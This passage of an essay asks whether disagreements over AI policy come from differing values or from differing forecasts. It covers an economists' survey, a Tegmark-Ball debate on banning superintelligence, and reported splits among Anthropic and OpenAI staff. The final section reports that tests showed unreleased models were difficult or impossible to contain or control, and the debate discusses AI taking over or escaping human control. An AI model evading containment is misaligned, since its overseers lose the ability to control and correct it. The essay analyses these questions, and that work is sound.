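| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | −2 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Guaranteed job for anyone who wants one | 0 | +1 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

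Economists expected the job guarantee to increase labour force participation more than any of the other policies, but supported it least. Most of them favoured better unemployment insurance, though they expected it to have no effect on participation or growth. They expected a huge federal AI research programme to raise growth the most, but fewer of them supported it than supported retraining.

These answers would make little sense if economists cared only about growth and employment. But values need not explain the rest, because policies have many effects that the survey did not ask people to predict. Some economists liked unemployment insurance because they thought it would make society more stable, which is also a belief about its effects. Others may have opposed the job guarantee because they expected the government to run it badly. The figures are also medians for the whole group, so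 the few economists who supported the job guarantee may have been the ones who expected it to work best.

The 43-point gap between economists and the public over guaranteed jobs could reflect different values or different expectations. Economists may care less than other people about everyone having work, or they may have a lower opinion of the jobs the government would create.

The same caution applies to studies of p(doom) and policy. Even if people's p(doom) barely correlated with their opinions of a pause, those opinions might still correlate with their beliefs about whether a pause would work.

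Karger and colleagues also found that economists' disagreements about growth, employment and inequality in an age of advanced AI came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon it would arrive. Likewise, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration expected powerful AI this century but not extinction.

### Tegmark and Ball on banning superintelligence

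In November 2025, Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated whether governments should ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Tegmark, an MIT professor, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had published a statement calling for such a ban. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Liron Shapira, who believes that p(doom) is a good way to find out where people stand, hosted the debate.

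More than an hour into the debate in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the host, Shapira, asked both men for their probabilities. Ball put the chance that AI would take over the world and kill large numbers of people at "sub 1%", then at about 0.01%. Tegmark thought there was a more than 90% chance that people would lose control of superintelligence if governments did not regulate it. In a recap after the debate, published with the transcript, Shapira said that their policies were "totally downstream" of these probabilities. He thought they would have very similar ideas about policy if their estimates met somewhere around 25% or 40%.

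The two numbers are estimates for slightly different events, since people could lose control of AI without dying in large numbers. Tegmark stressed that his figure assumed no regulation, and said he was quite optimistic overall because he expected China, and perhaps the United States, to prevent a race to superintelligence. But these differences can't account for most of the gap between 0.01% and 90%, so the two men do disagree about AI.

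Ball's low figure could also be enough to explain why he opposes a ban. In a world of 8.2 billion people, removing a 0.01% risk of everyone dying saves an expected 820,000 lives. If each year of delay to AI medicine led to 6 million deaths, as in the earlier example, a ban that delayed it by more than about seven weeks would not be worthwhile.

Tegmark does not think that a ban on superintelligence would delay medicine much. He distinguishes superintelligence from controllable AI tools, which he believes could cure cancer. Ball thinks that superintelligence would be hard to define in law and that a ban would probably prohibit many useful systems. They therefore disagree about how many of AI's benefits a ban would block, as well as about the danger. If Tegmark is right that it would block almost none, even someone with a p(doom) of 0.01% should support it.

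Ball also gave reasons that would still apply at a much higher p(doom). He said that a regulator with power to approve AI systems in advance might make AI less safe as well as slowing innovation. He feared that the ban would allow only a government monopoly or a cartel of governments to study superintelligence. His own nightmare was a tyranny in which a few people control the technology and most of the population has little power. Someone who shared these beliefs could reasonably oppose the ban even with a p(doom) of 40%, just as Ines opposed a halt at 90%.

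Shapira's explanation is therefore too simple. The debate supports the broader idea that their policy dispute comes from differing beliefs, since they argued mostly about what AI and regulators would do. It gives much less support to the claim that one belief, p(doom), determines everything else.

Part of the disagreement between Tegmark and Ball was about who should bear the burden of proof. Tegmark wanted companies to demonstrate that an AI system is safe before they release it, as drug companies do. Ball wanted the supporters of any new regulator to show that it would do more good than harm. Where people place the burden depends partly on how likely they think it is that an unsafe system will be released or that a regulator will do more harm than good, but also on which mistake they would regret more.

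Ball also predicted that many signatories of the statement had concerns quite different from Tegmark's, and Tegmark agreed. Tegmark said a former head of the US military feared losing control of AI, while Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders worried that workers would come to depend on handouts. Religious leaders saw a threat to human dignity. Some of these people might support a ban even if they believed p(doom) was zero.

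Tegmark and Ball were closer on narrower proposals than one would expect from their p(doom) estimates. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with a single light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a new system will not overthrow the US government. Ball said that, depending on the details, he would be open to working out guarantees for AI companies to give about tests of their models.

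Tegmark and Ball also seem to share an important aim. Tegmark ended by calling for a future in which people stay in charge and AI remains a tool. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) describes an October 2026 lecture by Ball, who was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He urged his audience to reject the idea that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. He said that many in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If he is right, a forecast is leading some people in the AI industry to help bring about a future they don't want.

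### Divided staff at the AI companies

People may disagree about AI policy because they have seen different evidence, but this explanation is less convincing when they work for the same company. In November 2026 Mills, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. Tests had shown that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control.

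Some of the employees believed that researchers could fix the problem, while others doubted it and said that the companies should stop training new models. Their policy dispute does seem to follow from differing forecasts about whether better methods of control will arrive in time. Two employees could agree on how dangerous the current models are and still disagree about whether to train another, because one is more hopeful about next year's research.

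Employees were also debating whether to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company would still train and use it. This is another disagreement about what a policy would achieve, and it would matter even to people who all put avoiding a catastrophe above almost everything else.

Mills gives no probabilities and doesn't say how many employees were on each side, so it is impossible to tell whether those who want to stop would change their minds if someone found a promising method of control. Some might object on principle, as Häggström does. People who feared the models may also have been more willing to talk to a journalist.

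Employees gave Mills two different complaints about their executives. Some with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is a complaint about attitudes. Several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which is a complaint about beliefs. Showing executives the test results might be enough to change company policy if the complaint about beliefs is correct, but it might not be if the complaint about attitudes is correct, because executives may already understand the results.
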